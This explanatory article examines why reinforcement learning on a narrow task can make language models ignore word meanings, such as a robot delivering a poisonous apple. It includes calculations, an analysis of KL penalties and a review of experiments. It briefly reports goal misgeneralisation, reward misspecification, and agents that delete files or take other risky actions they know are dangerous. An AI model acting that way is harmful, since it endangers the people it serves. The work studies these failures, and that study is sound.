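# Loss of semantic understanding in language models trained by reinforcement learning on a narrow task

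## What does it mean for a model to lose the meaning of a word?

A language model trained by reward on a single skill can lose semantic understanding, which means it no longer acts on word meanings that it acted on before. In a hypothetical example, a language model controls a household robot, and engineers reward it each time it answers the request "bring me an apple to eat" by delivering an apple. All the apples in training are ordinary. Later the robot meets an apple labeled "poisonous". Before the reward training, the model would have left that apple alone, but now it delivers it. Researchers have tested parts of this scenario in simulated households, text games and question answering.

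*Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) sorts the properties of a phrase by their origin. An apple on a toothpick is red because apples are red, but it is unstable only because of the combination. An added word can also cancel a property, as in "rotten apple", since a rotten apple is not crisp. "Poisonous" likewise cancels "edible", the property on which the whole request depends, but a poisonous apple is still an apple, unlike a fake one. The trained model in the example can therefore recognise apples perfectly well and satisfy the literal wording of the request, even though "poisonous" no longer affects its behaviour as it should.

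### How a model learns words, and what reward changes

A language model first learns words by prediction, in a stage called pretraining. Developers feed it a vast range of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that really comes next gets a higher probability. In the notation of *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026), pretraining minimises the average of

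−log p_θ(x_{k+1} | x_{1:k}),

where x_{1:k} is the text so far, x_{k+1} the next token and θ the weights. Nobody gives the model a definition of "poisonous". But stories in which someone eats a poisonous mushroom tend to go on to sickness and doctors, and a model that predicts such continuations well has to carry some information about what poison does.

Post-training is any training that comes after pretraining. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tries outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings of answers, a method called RL from human feedback, which the RLHF Book, an online textbook, describes as one component of post-training. A philosophical paper, *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content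 in Large Language Models?* (2025), contrasts pretraining, which penalises only the difference between the predicted token and the actual one, with human feedback, in which raters mark an answer down because its meaning is inappropriate. A reward for delivered apples depends on whether an apple arrives, so it neither draws on the range of human writing, as pretraining does, nor reflects whether the behaviour makes sense to anyone, as human ratings do.

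Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, set the SFT and RL objectives side by side. For a prompt x, an answer y and a policy π (the model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability), training minimises the average of

SFT: −log π(y | x), with y drawn from a fixed source of example answers

RL: −A(x, y) log π(y | x), with y drawn from π itself

The factor A is the advantage, which measures how well an answer scored compared with other answers to the same prompt. In one RL step, the model might attempt the same request four times. Two attempts deliver an apple and earn 1, and two fail and earn 0. The average is 0.5, so the successful attempts have a positive advantage and the failures a negative one. The update makes the outputs in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. The next step repeats this process with the slightly changed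 model.

Most experiments on this subject use one of two RL algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) clips the ratio between an output's new and old probability, so changing that probability a lot in a single update brings little benefit. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group, as in the four attempts above.

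Text that the model under training produces itself is on-policy data. RL normally learns from such data, while ordinary SFT learns from text that came from elsewhere. To measure how far training has moved a model, researchers use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ_y π(y | x) log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)],

where π₀ is the starting model, that is, the model before the RL in question. It is zero when the two agree exactly. Suppose that only two answers are possible, and that the starting model gives the first a probability of 0.95 and the trained model 0.5. The divergence is then about 0.83 with natural logarithms. If the two models swap places in the formula it is about 0.49, so the direction matters. Many RL set-ups subtract a KL penalty from the reward. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the quantity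 to be maximised as the average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where a larger β ties the model more tightly to its starting point.

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. Researchers usually detect it as a fall in accuracy on tasks outside the new training. The apple case may not lower this accuracy, because it concerns a situation that is out-of-distribution for the RL stage, meaning unlike those the model trained on in that stage. Every apple in RL was good, but the phrase "poisonous apple" was not unusual in pretraining, which covers fairy tales and toxicology.

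### Erased, unused or outweighed

Three different changes inside the model could produce the same bad delivery. The training may have erased the knowledge that poison harms the person who eats it. It may have left the knowledge in place but cut its influence on action, so that the model does not consult it while fetching. Or the knowledge may still influence the action and lose to a stronger trained tendency to fetch. A simplified formula separates the three. Let the log-odds that the model takes the apple be

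t − w · d,

where d is how strongly the model's internal state registers danger, w is how much that signal counts in the choice of action, and t is the general tendency to fetch. Erasure sets d to zero whatever the label reads. Unused knowledge means that d is intact and w is near zero when the model acts. Outweighed knowledge means that d and w are both intact and t has grown larger than their product. (How reward for ordinary apples could change these quantities is a separate calculation.)

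The explanations make different predictions if someone asks the model "is this apple safe to eat?" and then leaves it to act.

| Explanation | When asked | When acting | If the label goes from "may upset the stomach" to "deadly" | If the instruction adds "check for danger first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased | Wrong, or no better than guessing | Delivers the apple | No change | No change |
| Unused | Right | Delivers the apple | No change | Should stop delivering |
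| Outweighed | Right | Delivers the apple | Delivers it less often | May deliver it less often |

Asking the question by itself therefore shows whether the model's knowledge has been erased or kept. To find out whether kept knowledge is unused or outweighed, researchers have to change the scene in which the model acts, and varying the severity of the label is the cleaner way to do this.

Animal psychologists have used a close relative of this test since the 1980s. As *Place vs. Response Learning* describes, they train a rat to obtain food, then make the food repellent, most often by pairing it with an injection that causes illness. If the rat keeps performing the trained action, they conclude that it is acting from habit, and if it stops, that it was acting to get the food. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that if the food was not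 properly devalued, experimenters will mistake goal-directed actions for habits. With a language model, the corresponding check is to ask it about this same apple, in the same scene and wording, before concluding anything from the fact that it fetches the apple.

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, compared what nine general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, said about risky actions with what they did. They used 328 episodes in which an agent using software tools had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. Every model called the action risky more than 98% of the time when given a short description of the episode. The models did so in 60 to 88% of cases when given the full record. They acted safely in only 5 to 26% of cases when placed in the same situation just before the risky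 step.

Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Every episode was risky, so a model could have passed the first test by always answering "yes", while the acting test required the top safety score. But the drop is too large for scoring alone to explain, and erasure cannot explain it if the answers reflect real knowledge. Safety guidelines in the prompt raised safe action from 16% to 69% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 18% to 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only from 5% to 17% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The larger gains are consistent with the models having knowledge they weren't using, but don't prove it, because a guideline may make a model consider a danger it had ignored or may make it give more weight to one it had already considered.

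The gap between recognising a danger and dealing with it also depends heavily on the kind of danger. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) placed eleven models in simulated kitchens with hazards such as a phone in the sink. Given a written description of the scene, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognised 92.5% of hazards when asked and dealt with 60.1% when it also had a chore to finish, though it was tested on only 100 examples. For fire hazards, both figures were 100%. For hazards that could make someone trip or fall, it recognised 76.5% and dealt with 11.8%. With images alone, it recognised just over half of all hazards, so much of what looks like ignoring a hazard's meaning can be a failure to see the hazard.

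Neither team had trained its models by RL on a narrow task, so the gap between a model's answers and its actions exists in ordinary models too. An experiment on narrow RL therefore has to run both tests on the starting model as well, to show that the gap grew during training.

The best example of outweighed knowledge comes from a gambling game. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) had Gemma 2, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, choose among buttons with unknown payouts. They told it to follow a standard rule that adds a bonus for buttons it has seldom tried. The model worked out the rule in writing before each choice, and 87% of its calculations picked out the right button. Yet even after a correct calculation, it pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best of the buttons it had already tried. An existing preference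 for buttons that had already been rewarded seems to have outweighed the calculation, though a model may also write a calculation that has little influence on its next output. These results came before any RL on the game. When the team then trained smaller versions of the model by RL, those versions explored more, and the gap between what they worked out and what they did narrowed. The reward in that game depended on the neglected knowledge, unlike the reward in the apple case.

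A wrong answer is weak evidence that a model's knowledge has been erased, because accuracy at a single moment cannot show whether the knowledge is gone or only inaccessible (Palit, Draye and colleagues, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026). One test is to retrain the model on part of the old material and see how much of the knowledge returns. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within 150 steps of training on a new one, but retraining on half of the old data brought it back to nearly 100%. If the knowledge had been erased, accuracy would have stayed near zero after retraining. The experiment shows how the test works, but it used supervised training, so it doesn't show what RL does.

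Researchers can also use probing, in which they train a simple classifier to read a fact from the model's internal state. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe found the correct value in 74% of the trials where the model had given a wrong one, 37 times the rate of chance. Such a result is evidence against erasure, but it cannot show whether the knowledge was unused or outweighed. As *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses, probing measures whether information is available, not whether it has a causal role in the output.

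Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, applied both kinds of measurement to adjectives. One task tests whether a true sentence must remain true when its adjective is removed. For example, "the alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that the thief was arrested. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 78 out of 100 on this task before instruction tuning (post-training to follow requests) and 18 after it, while probes found the relevant information in both tuned and untuned models. However, three models in the study share exactly the same score of 78.49, which suggests that each gave one answer to every item. Llama 2's fall may therefore reflect a new default answer more than any change in how it handles adjectives, so it is not clear evidence that the model kept the meaning but stopped using it. A test that includes a question about the poisonous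 apple should also include one about a good apple, to check whether the model gives the same answer to both.

### Failures that only resemble a loss

Sometimes the reward was wrong. If poisonous apples had appeared in training and earned the same point as the others, the model would have learned what its designers rewarded. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a similar case, a summarisation task in which the reward measured overlap in wording rather than understanding. In the apple case as described, every reward was correct, but training included no poisonous apples. Competent pursuit of the wrong goal after such training is called goal misgeneralisation.

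The model may also have lacked the information it needed. *STOCKTAKE* (2026), a test in which agents manage an inventory from noisy weekly signals, compares each agent with a reference player that lacks the same information. With a better-informed reference player, the test could not distinguish agents that did not know from agents that knew but did not act. Likewise, the label on the apple has to be in the model's input.

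Finally, a model that succeeds in training may never have understood the word. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on household text games after replacing each description with a vector that carried no meaning. On games with familiar vocabulary, it scored 0.58 out of 1, the same as an agent with pretrained word vectors. On games with new words, it scored 0.15 and the other agent scored 0.43. The first agent had no word meanings to lose, but this affected its score only on the games with new words.

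## Why could reward for one skill make a model ignore a word such as "poisonous"?

Reward for fetching ordinary apples can overwhelm the effect of the word "poisonous" without changing that effect at all. A small calculation shows how. Suppose the robot has two actions, take and leave, and takes an apple with probability p. Each word in the apple's description adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of taking it:

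ordinary apple: log [p / (1 − p)] = a

poisonous apple: log [p / (1 − p)] = a + c

Here a is the weight on "apple" and c is the weight on "poisonous". In the earlier formula t − w · d, a corresponds to t and c corresponds to −w · d. Suppose the starting model takes ordinary apples 50% of the time and poisonous ones 2% of the time. Then a is 0 and c is −3.89.

### What reward does to the two weights

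In training the robot meets only ordinary apples, and earns 1 for taking an apple and 0 for leaving it. Its average reward is therefore p. The gradient, which is the rate at which the average reward rises as each weight rises, is

for a: p(1 − p)

for c: 0

The first line is the two-action case of a general formula for a language model's output probabilities. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) uses that formula to work out how one update changes a token's probability. The second line is zero because the word "poisonous" never occurs in training. Each update raises a and leaves c at −3.89.

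Once *a* has risen by 3, the robot takes 95% of ordinary apples and 29% of poisonous ones. Once it has risen by 6, the robot takes 99.8% of ordinary apples and 89% of poisonous ones. The word "poisonous" still lowers the log-odds by the same amount as before, so this is a case of outweighed knowledge.

Most of the harm comes late, when training seems nearly finished. If each update adds 0.1 times the gradient, a reaches 3 after about 260 updates and 6 after about 4,150. Between those two points, the chance of taking a poisonous apple triples, but the average reward rises only from 0.95 to 0.998, so a developer who watched only the reward would see little change.

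GRPO shortens this second stretch. Mroueh (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the reward, which is √(p(1 − p)) when the reward is 0 or 1. In the apple model, this changes the gradient for a to √(p(1 − p)), which shrinks more slowly as p nears 1. With the same step size, a then reaches 3 after about 85 updates and 6 after about 400.

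### What erasure would predict instead

If training had erased the meaning of "poisonous", c would be 0 and the robot would treat both kinds of apple alike. After a rise of 3, it would take 95% of poisonous apples, compared with 29% if the meaning were only outweighed. For the severity test described earlier, suppose the label "deadly" is worth −8. After a rise of 6, the robot would take 99.8% of deadly apples if the meanings were erased, compared with 12% if they were only outweighed.

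A third possibility is that the model retains the meaning of "poisonous" and only part of its new tendency carries over from "apple" to "poisonous apple". The table compares the three possibilities.

| Rise in a | Ordinary apple | Poisonous apple, whole rise carries over | Poisonous apple, half carries over | Poisonous apple, meaning erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% | 3% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 29% | 8% | 95% |
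| 6 | 99.8% | 89% | 29% | 99.8% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 75% | over 99.9% |

In the last row, the outweighed model leaves about two poisonous apples in a thousand. An experimenter who ran 100 trials would probably see it take every one and might wrongly conclude that it had lost the meaning of "poisonous". Measuring the model's probabilities is a better test. If the whole rise carries over, the odds of taking an ordinary apple stay 49 times those of taking a poisonous one, however long training lasts.

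How much carries over in a real model depends on how similar its internal states are for the two prompts. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, writes the effect of RL on any one prompt as a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples. One part of each weight is the similarity between the internal states for the two texts. For texts chosen from different examples, the average cosine similarity was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the states point in the same direction. Both models have about three billion parameters. When no two states point in opposing directions, this part of the update favours the rewarded token on every prompt, whatever the prompt is about.

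As a rough guide, if 0.6 of the rise carried over, a rise of 6 would lead the robot to take 43% of poisonous apples. "An apple" and "a poisonous apple" share most of their words, so they may well be more similar than unrelated texts are on average. But the similarity of internal states is only part of the weight. According to Tomihari, the other part, which depends on how the whole network changes, is what lets a model learn to treat different prompts differently.

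### Why a KL penalty cannot tell the apples apart

A KL penalty of strength β, calculated on the training prompts, limits how far a can rise. The quantity to maximise is now p − β · KL(π ‖ π₀), and its gradient for a is

p(1 − p) · [1 − β · (rise in a)].

This reaches zero when the rise equals 1/β, so a penalty of 1/3 stops the rise at 3 and a penalty of 0.1 stops it at 10. The same result holds for any number of possible answers. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that the best policy is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. Researchers in control theory had found this form by 2007, and Dymetman notes that work on language models largely rediscovered it. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) says that such training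 "preserves the base policy while exponentially tilting it by the reward".

In the apple task, a stronger penalty reduces both harm and skill. With β = 1, the robot takes only 5% of poisonous apples, but also only 73% of ordinary ones. No value of β prevents the harm without reducing the skill, because the penalty applies to the training prompts, none of which mentions poison.

A developer could apply the penalty, but no reward, to prompts about poisonous apples. The best policy would then have a higher by 1/β and c lower by the same amount, so the robot would still take 2% of poisonous apples. The word "poisonous" would therefore have a larger effect than it did at the start. But the developer would need to have thought of poisonous apples in advance.

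With GRPO, the same penalty restrains the model much less. In Mroueh's analysis, the penalty in each round of training allows a rise of about 1/(β√(p(1 − p))), where p is the success rate after the previous round. This is at least 2/β, and it grows as the model succeeds more often. For the apple model with β = 1, the permitted rise goes from 2 to 3.1, then 4.9, then 11.6. After the fourth round the robot takes almost every poisonous apple, whereas the plain objective with the same β would have stopped at 5%.

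Those figures apply when each round finds the exact best policy and GRPO's usual clipping is off. Real training can stop far short of this limit. When Mroueh trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters on school maths problems with β = 0.1, the model's average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5% over one pass through the data.

### Adding a few poisonous apples to training

The most direct remedy is to let the robot meet poisonous apples and penalise it for taking them. Suppose 5% of the apples in training are poisonous, and taking one earns −1. If q is the chance of taking a poisonous apple, the gradients become

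for a: 0.95 · p(1 − p) − 0.05 · q(1 − q)

for c: −0.05 · q(1 − q)

Now c can fall, which makes "poisonous" a stronger deterrent. It hardly moves at first because the starting model takes only 2% of poisonous apples and so rarely incurs the penalty. The initial gradient for c is about −0.001, compared with about 0.24 for a. By the time a has reached 3, the correction to c is about ten times as large. If the calculation continues in small steps, the chance of taking a poisonous apple rises from 2% to about 32% before slowly falling. The counterexamples eventually work, but if a developer stopped training near the peak, the robot would take poisonous apples much more often than the starting model did.

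GRPO also gives the model few chances to learn from rare mistakes. If the model has a 2% chance of taking the apple on each attempt, nearly three in four groups of 16 attempts contain no mistake. All the attempts in such a group earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result about this problem. For any prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3. The constant depends on the length of the output and on how sensitive the network is to its weights. The model therefore learns almost nothing from a prompt on which every likely answer earns nearly the same reward, even if that reward is poor. Three of the seven datasets in the benchmark they studied contained many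 such prompts.

The vanishing gradients that Razin and colleagues describe can also make the damage hard to repair with RL. If a has risen by 10, the robot takes 99.8% of poisonous apples. It is penalised almost every time, but it so rarely leaves one that RL has little better behaviour to reinforce. The gradient from one penalised poisonous apple has a size of about 0.002. A supervised example of leaving the apple gives a gradient of about 0.998, some 450 times as large. Razin and colleagues found that a short supervised stage before RL was the most promising remedy for vanishing gradients. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts let the later RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

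### Limits of the calculation

The apple model gives "poisonous" its own weight, which training on other words cannot change, so it cannot count as evidence against erasure of the word's meaning. In a neural network, the same parameters process many words, so training on ordinary apples could change how the network handles "poisonous". Some evidence suggests that RL causes little change of this kind. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) compared the internal features of models after RL and after SFT, and found that RL largely preserved the starting model's features, while SFT quickly introduced specialised new ones. But this finding concerns features in general, and a single word could still be an exception.

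Real models also combine words in ways that addition cannot capture. "Not poisonous" should cancel the warning, while "not ripe" should add a mild one, so no fixed weight for "not" would work in both cases. A language model also often writes out reasoning before it acts, and the label can affect the outcome through that reasoning too.

Another assumption is that the whole rise comes from "apple". If every training scene also takes place in a kitchen and includes the request "to eat", those features receive the same gradient as "apple", and the rise splits evenly among the three. A robot trained this way would be a little more cautious about a poisonous apple in a garage, because only two thirds of the rise would apply there. If every training apple lacked a label, part of the rise could come from the absence of a label, and that part would not apply to a poisonous apple with a label.

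Something close to the constant push in this calculation can still produce much of what RL adds to larger models. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) froze all of a model's weights and used RL on maths problems to train a single vector, which they added to the model's internal state at its last layer. The vector was the same for every prompt, but its effect depended on the model's starting probabilities, just as a rise of 3 moves one apple from 50% to 95% and the other from 2% to 29%.

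In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this vector closed more than half of the accuracy gap between the starting model and a fully trained one. It worked mainly by making the model begin its answer with "To". Adding that word to the end of each prompt, without any training, recovered about three quarters of the vector's gain. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained vectors at every layer, and these matched the maths performance of full RL.

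These experiments show that adding a fixed vector to a model's activations can be enough to earn the reward. They don't show that ordinary RL works this way, because the other weights were frozen and training could change only the vector. The effect of a vector added at an early layer can also vary with the prompt, since later layers process it together with the rest of the activations.

### Evidence that reward need not call on meaning

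The calculation assumes that a model can earn its reward without using most of what words mean. An early experiment with text adventure games supports this assumption. Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, trained agents on 12 games in which the player reads descriptions such as "you are in the living room" and chooses actions such as "move rug". The standard agent read the text with a small recurrent network (one that processes words in order) and learned to estimate the score each action would lead to.

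For a second agent, the team replaced every description and every action with a fixed random vector generated from its hash code. Two texts that differed by one word got unrelated vectors, so the agent could tell situations apart but couldn't tell what they meant. A third agent read the actions normally but saw only the name of its location. Each agent played each game for 100,000 steps in three separate runs.

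| Agent | Average final score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Full text | 0.21 |
| Hash codes | 0.25 |
| Location name only | 0.12 |

The agent with hash codes scored lower than the standard agent on only one game, *Zork I*, and almost twice as high on another, *Pentari*. The third agent's poor result suggests that being able to tell situations apart helped, even if their meaning did not matter. The games were mostly predictable, which favours memorising. When Yao and colleagues varied the random events from one episode to the next, scores fell, but the full-text and hash agents still scored about the same, around 17% of the maximum. This check used only one run per game.

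The lack of meaning in the standard agent's representations showed when the game changed. The team froze the text-reading part of each agent trained on *Zork I* and retrained the rest on a similar game, *Zork III*. The hash agent scored about 0.3 out of 7, and the standard agent scored lower. The standard agent had been free to learn from the words, but its representations were less useful in the new game than random codes. A fourth agent had also been trained to work out which action came between two successive descriptions. It scored about 1 after 10,000 steps on *Zork III*, while agents trained on that game from scratch reached about 0.4 after 100,000.

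All of these agents were small, and none of them had learned language before the games began, so the experiment shows only that the reward did not require word meanings. They also chose from a list of valid actions, which made memorising easier. (Gruppi and colleagues later used the same kind of hash encoder for their agent without word meanings.)

Much larger and more recent models show similar signs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked internal features of a model during RL on maths problems and identified those whose strength rose with the reward. Most of them responded to paragraph breaks, new lines, section markers and the boundaries between steps of reasoning. One feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. In these short runs, RL mainly made the answers easier for the automatic checker to extract.

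When a model could earn the same reward by relying on any of several features of a prompt, it has to settle on one. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested whether it settles on the one easiest to detect. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with PPO to continue film reviews. In one task, each prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the model earned reward for positive text after a high rating and negative text after a low one. In the basic version of the training data, the word "review" followed every high rating and no low one, so the model could earn full reward by using either the rating or the word.

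The rating was the target feature, and the word "review" was the spurious one. In the apple case, the target feature is "safe to eat" and the spurious one is "apple", and the two always occur together in training. A poisonous apple corresponds to a low rating followed by "review".

The team measured how easy a feature was to detect before RL. They trained a classifier to find it in the model's internal state, then calculated how many bits it would take to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. Fewer bits mean the feature is easier to detect. In the film task, the rating took 207 bits and the word "review" took 117.

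Across tasks, the easier the target was to detect relative to the spurious feature, the more reward the trained model earned on prompts where the two disagreed. Cruz and colleagues then added training prompts in which the spurious feature appeared without the target, which are the equivalent of penalised poisonous apples. The harder the target was to detect, the more of these the model needed:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for spurious feature ÷ bits for target | Share of counterexamples needed |
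|---|---|---|---|
| "film" rather than "movie" | the article "A" before it | 0.65 | 1% |
| High rating | the word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| Even number of spaces | a dash at the start | 0.19 | 50% |

A model could learn the wrong lesson even from a large share of counterexamples. In the task with the spaces, the model trained on 50% counterexamples did well on prompts like those counterexamples but failed when both features were present. It seems to have learned to write negative text whatever the prompt, like a robot that refuses every apple.

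These results suggest that a model is likely to rely on "apple" if that is easier to detect than "safe to eat". But the comparison with the apple case is limited, because most of the features were arbitrary marks such as dashes and spaces, and each task had only one spurious feature. The team also discarded training runs that failed on prompts with neither feature. Most importantly, the experiment tested which new habit a model picks up, whereas the robot already avoids poison before RL starts and would have to override that.

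Later results on larger models are more mixed. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, trained Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a misleading pattern. Accuracy was often lower at 90%, but in some maths tasks it was the same or slightly higher. They compared SFT with two methods that learn from fixed pairs or ratings of answers, so none of the models learned from on-policy data.

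*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) used RL to train agents that could call tools while answering questions and solving maths problems. The agents learned to pick a tool based on a superficial cue in the prompt, even when the task didn't need the tool. The effect was stronger when the cue and the tool were related in meaning, and it largely disappeared when the correlation between cue and task fell below about 80%. In the apple case the correlation is perfect. Adding a reward for using tools only when necessary removed the shortcut without lowering task performance, but a developer could add such a reward only after recognising which behaviours the original reward treated the same.

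## What happens to word meanings when small models are trained on text games?

Small language models trained by reward on text games come to depend heavily on the games' exact wording. It is less clear whether they also lose the meanings of words. Gruppi and colleagues claim this most directly. They call the loss semantic degeneration, in which training on a narrow task shifts a model's internal representation of words away from their ordinary relations of meaning.

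### Household games and *Zork I*

Gruppi and colleagues used two kinds of game, TextWorld Commonsense and the classic text adventure *Zork I*. In TextWorld Commonsense, the agent tidies a house and earns points for putting things where they belong, so everyday knowledge helps. For example, it might read that a dirty whisk is on a chair, then choose between opening the dishwasher, opening the cutlery drawer and taking the whisk. In *Zork I*, the player isn't told the goal in advance.

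Each agent had two parts. A language model turned the description and the possible actions into vectors, and a smaller decision network used those vectors to estimate the score that each action would lead to. Training reduced the squared error

[r + γ · max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a)]²,

where Q(o, a) is the estimate for action a after description o, r is the reward received, o′ is the next description, a′ is any action available there and γ is a discount on later reward. In other words, the agent adjusts each estimate towards the reward it just received plus its own best estimate for the next step.

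The language models were ALBERT and RoBERTa, which had learned language by filling in hidden words. Training changed only the decision network in the frozen version of each agent, but also changed the language model's weights in the reward-tuned version. The agents played the household games for five runs of 100 episodes each and *Zork I* for three runs of 100,000 steps each.

On both kinds of game, the reward-tuned agents scored substantially lower during training than the frozen ones, and their scores never reached a stable maximum. Frozen models also did better on four other text adventures.

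The team then reworded the game descriptions, either with an automatic paraphraser or by replacing words with synonyms and more general terms. The frozen RoBERTa agent scored about as well as before. On *Zork I*, the reward-tuned agent's score fell. An agent that read only hash codes scored nothing on that game, because any change in wording produces an unrelated code.

A plot of RoBERTa's word vectors suggests what happened inside the model. After the model was tuned on *Zork I*, "bloody axe" had moved closer to "kitchen". The two terms occur together early in the game, in a situation that earns reward. "Egg" and "nest", which also occur in a rewarded sequence, had moved away from "chicken", a word the game never uses. The training error depends only on how well the agent predicts its score. If two phrases both signal that a reward is near, making their vectors more alike can reduce the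 error, while losing the link between eggs and chickens does not in itself increase it.

If the same process moved "poisonous" away from "sickness" and "death", it would weaken the danger signal d in the earlier formula, which would be a form of erasure. But the plot is weak evidence for a general loss, because it shows only a few words from one game and reduces vectors with hundreds of dimensions to two, which can distort the distances between them. Measuring the similarity of many word pairs before and after training would be a stronger test.

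### Could unstable inputs explain the low scores?

Gruppi and colleagues point out another possible cause of the low training scores. As training changes the language model, the decision network receives different vectors for the same description. This would make learning harder even if all the relations between word meanings stayed the same. For example, if training applied the same rotation to every word vector, "egg" would be as close to "chicken" as before, but a decision network that had learned from the old vectors would respond wrongly to the new ones.

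The hash-code experiments support this explanation. Yao and colleagues found that their agents played as well with meaningless codes as with real text, and suggested that fixed, stable representations might make this kind of learning easier. Gruppi and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of how much losing word meanings could hurt performance. The table shows average scores, out of 1, on household games with familiar and with new vocabulary.

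| Agent | Medium games, familiar words | Medium games, new words | Hard games, familiar words | Hard games, new words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash codes | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Pretrained word vectors | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Frozen ALBERT | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.16 |
| Frozen RoBERTa | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

On medium games with familiar words, the hash agent, which has no word meanings, scored only 0.12 less than frozen RoBERTa. If tuning RoBERTa lowered its score by much more than that, lost meaning alone would be unlikely to explain the drop. On easy games, the hash agent scored 0.31 and frozen RoBERTa scored 0.94, so lost meaning could explain a much larger drop.

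The table also shows that freezing the language model isn't always enough. On hard games with new words, both frozen models lost more than half their score and did worse than the agent with simple word vectors. The frozen models kept whatever they had learned about the new words, but their decision networks had learned only from the training games.

The reworded games are better evidence of damage than the training scores, because an agent's vectors stop changing when training ends. But the tuned agent may have failed because its decision network had overfitted to the original wording. Researchers could separate the two explanations by freezing the tuned language model and training a new decision network on top of it. If the new network learned well, unstable inputs would be the likely cause of the low scores, whereas poor learning would mean the language model had lost something useful.

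Yao and colleagues ran this kind of test by moving a trained text reader from *Zork I* to *Zork III*, where it was less useful than random codes. They also plotted its vectors for situations in *Zork I*. Situations from its training were in one region and unfamiliar ones in another, even when their meanings were similar. But the reader had been trained only on the games, so it had no general word meanings to lose.

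### When the language model chooses the actions

Reward-tuning doesn't always lower training scores. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) used PPO to tune all the weights of Google's 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 in a game called BabyAI-Text. The agent moves around a room on a grid, reads descriptions such as "You see a green ball 3 steps forward", and follows instructions such as "go to the green ball". It has six commands, including "turn left", "go forward" and "pick up".

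This method, called GLAM, has no separate decision network. The language model gives each command a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) · P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) · …,

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the tokens of command a. The program then rescales the results so that the probabilities of the six commands sum to 1. After 250,000 steps the agent completed about 80% of its tasks.

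In another test, Carta and colleagues replaced the model's word-predicting output with a new, untrained network for choosing actions. The agent learned much more slowly and needed about 250,000 steps to overtake agents without pretraining. The team suggested that the new network first had to learn to interpret vectors designed for predicting words. The untrained decision networks in Gruppi and colleagues' agents also had to learn this, and they succeeded when the language model was frozen. The difficulty may therefore lie in learning to use vectors that keep changing.

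Carta and colleagues then tested the trained agent with different vocabulary. In one test they replaced "key" with "chair" and "ball" with "table", and in another they used less common colour words, such as "vermillion" for "red". They also invented words, so that a red key became a "faze dax". Finally, they replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "rotate left" for "turn left" and "move ahead" for "go forward". The table shows the share of tasks completed. An agent choosing at random completed 0.15 of them.

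| Change to the game | Starting model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| New nouns | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| New colour words | 0.16 | 0.87 |
| Invented nouns and colours | 0.11 | 0.88 |
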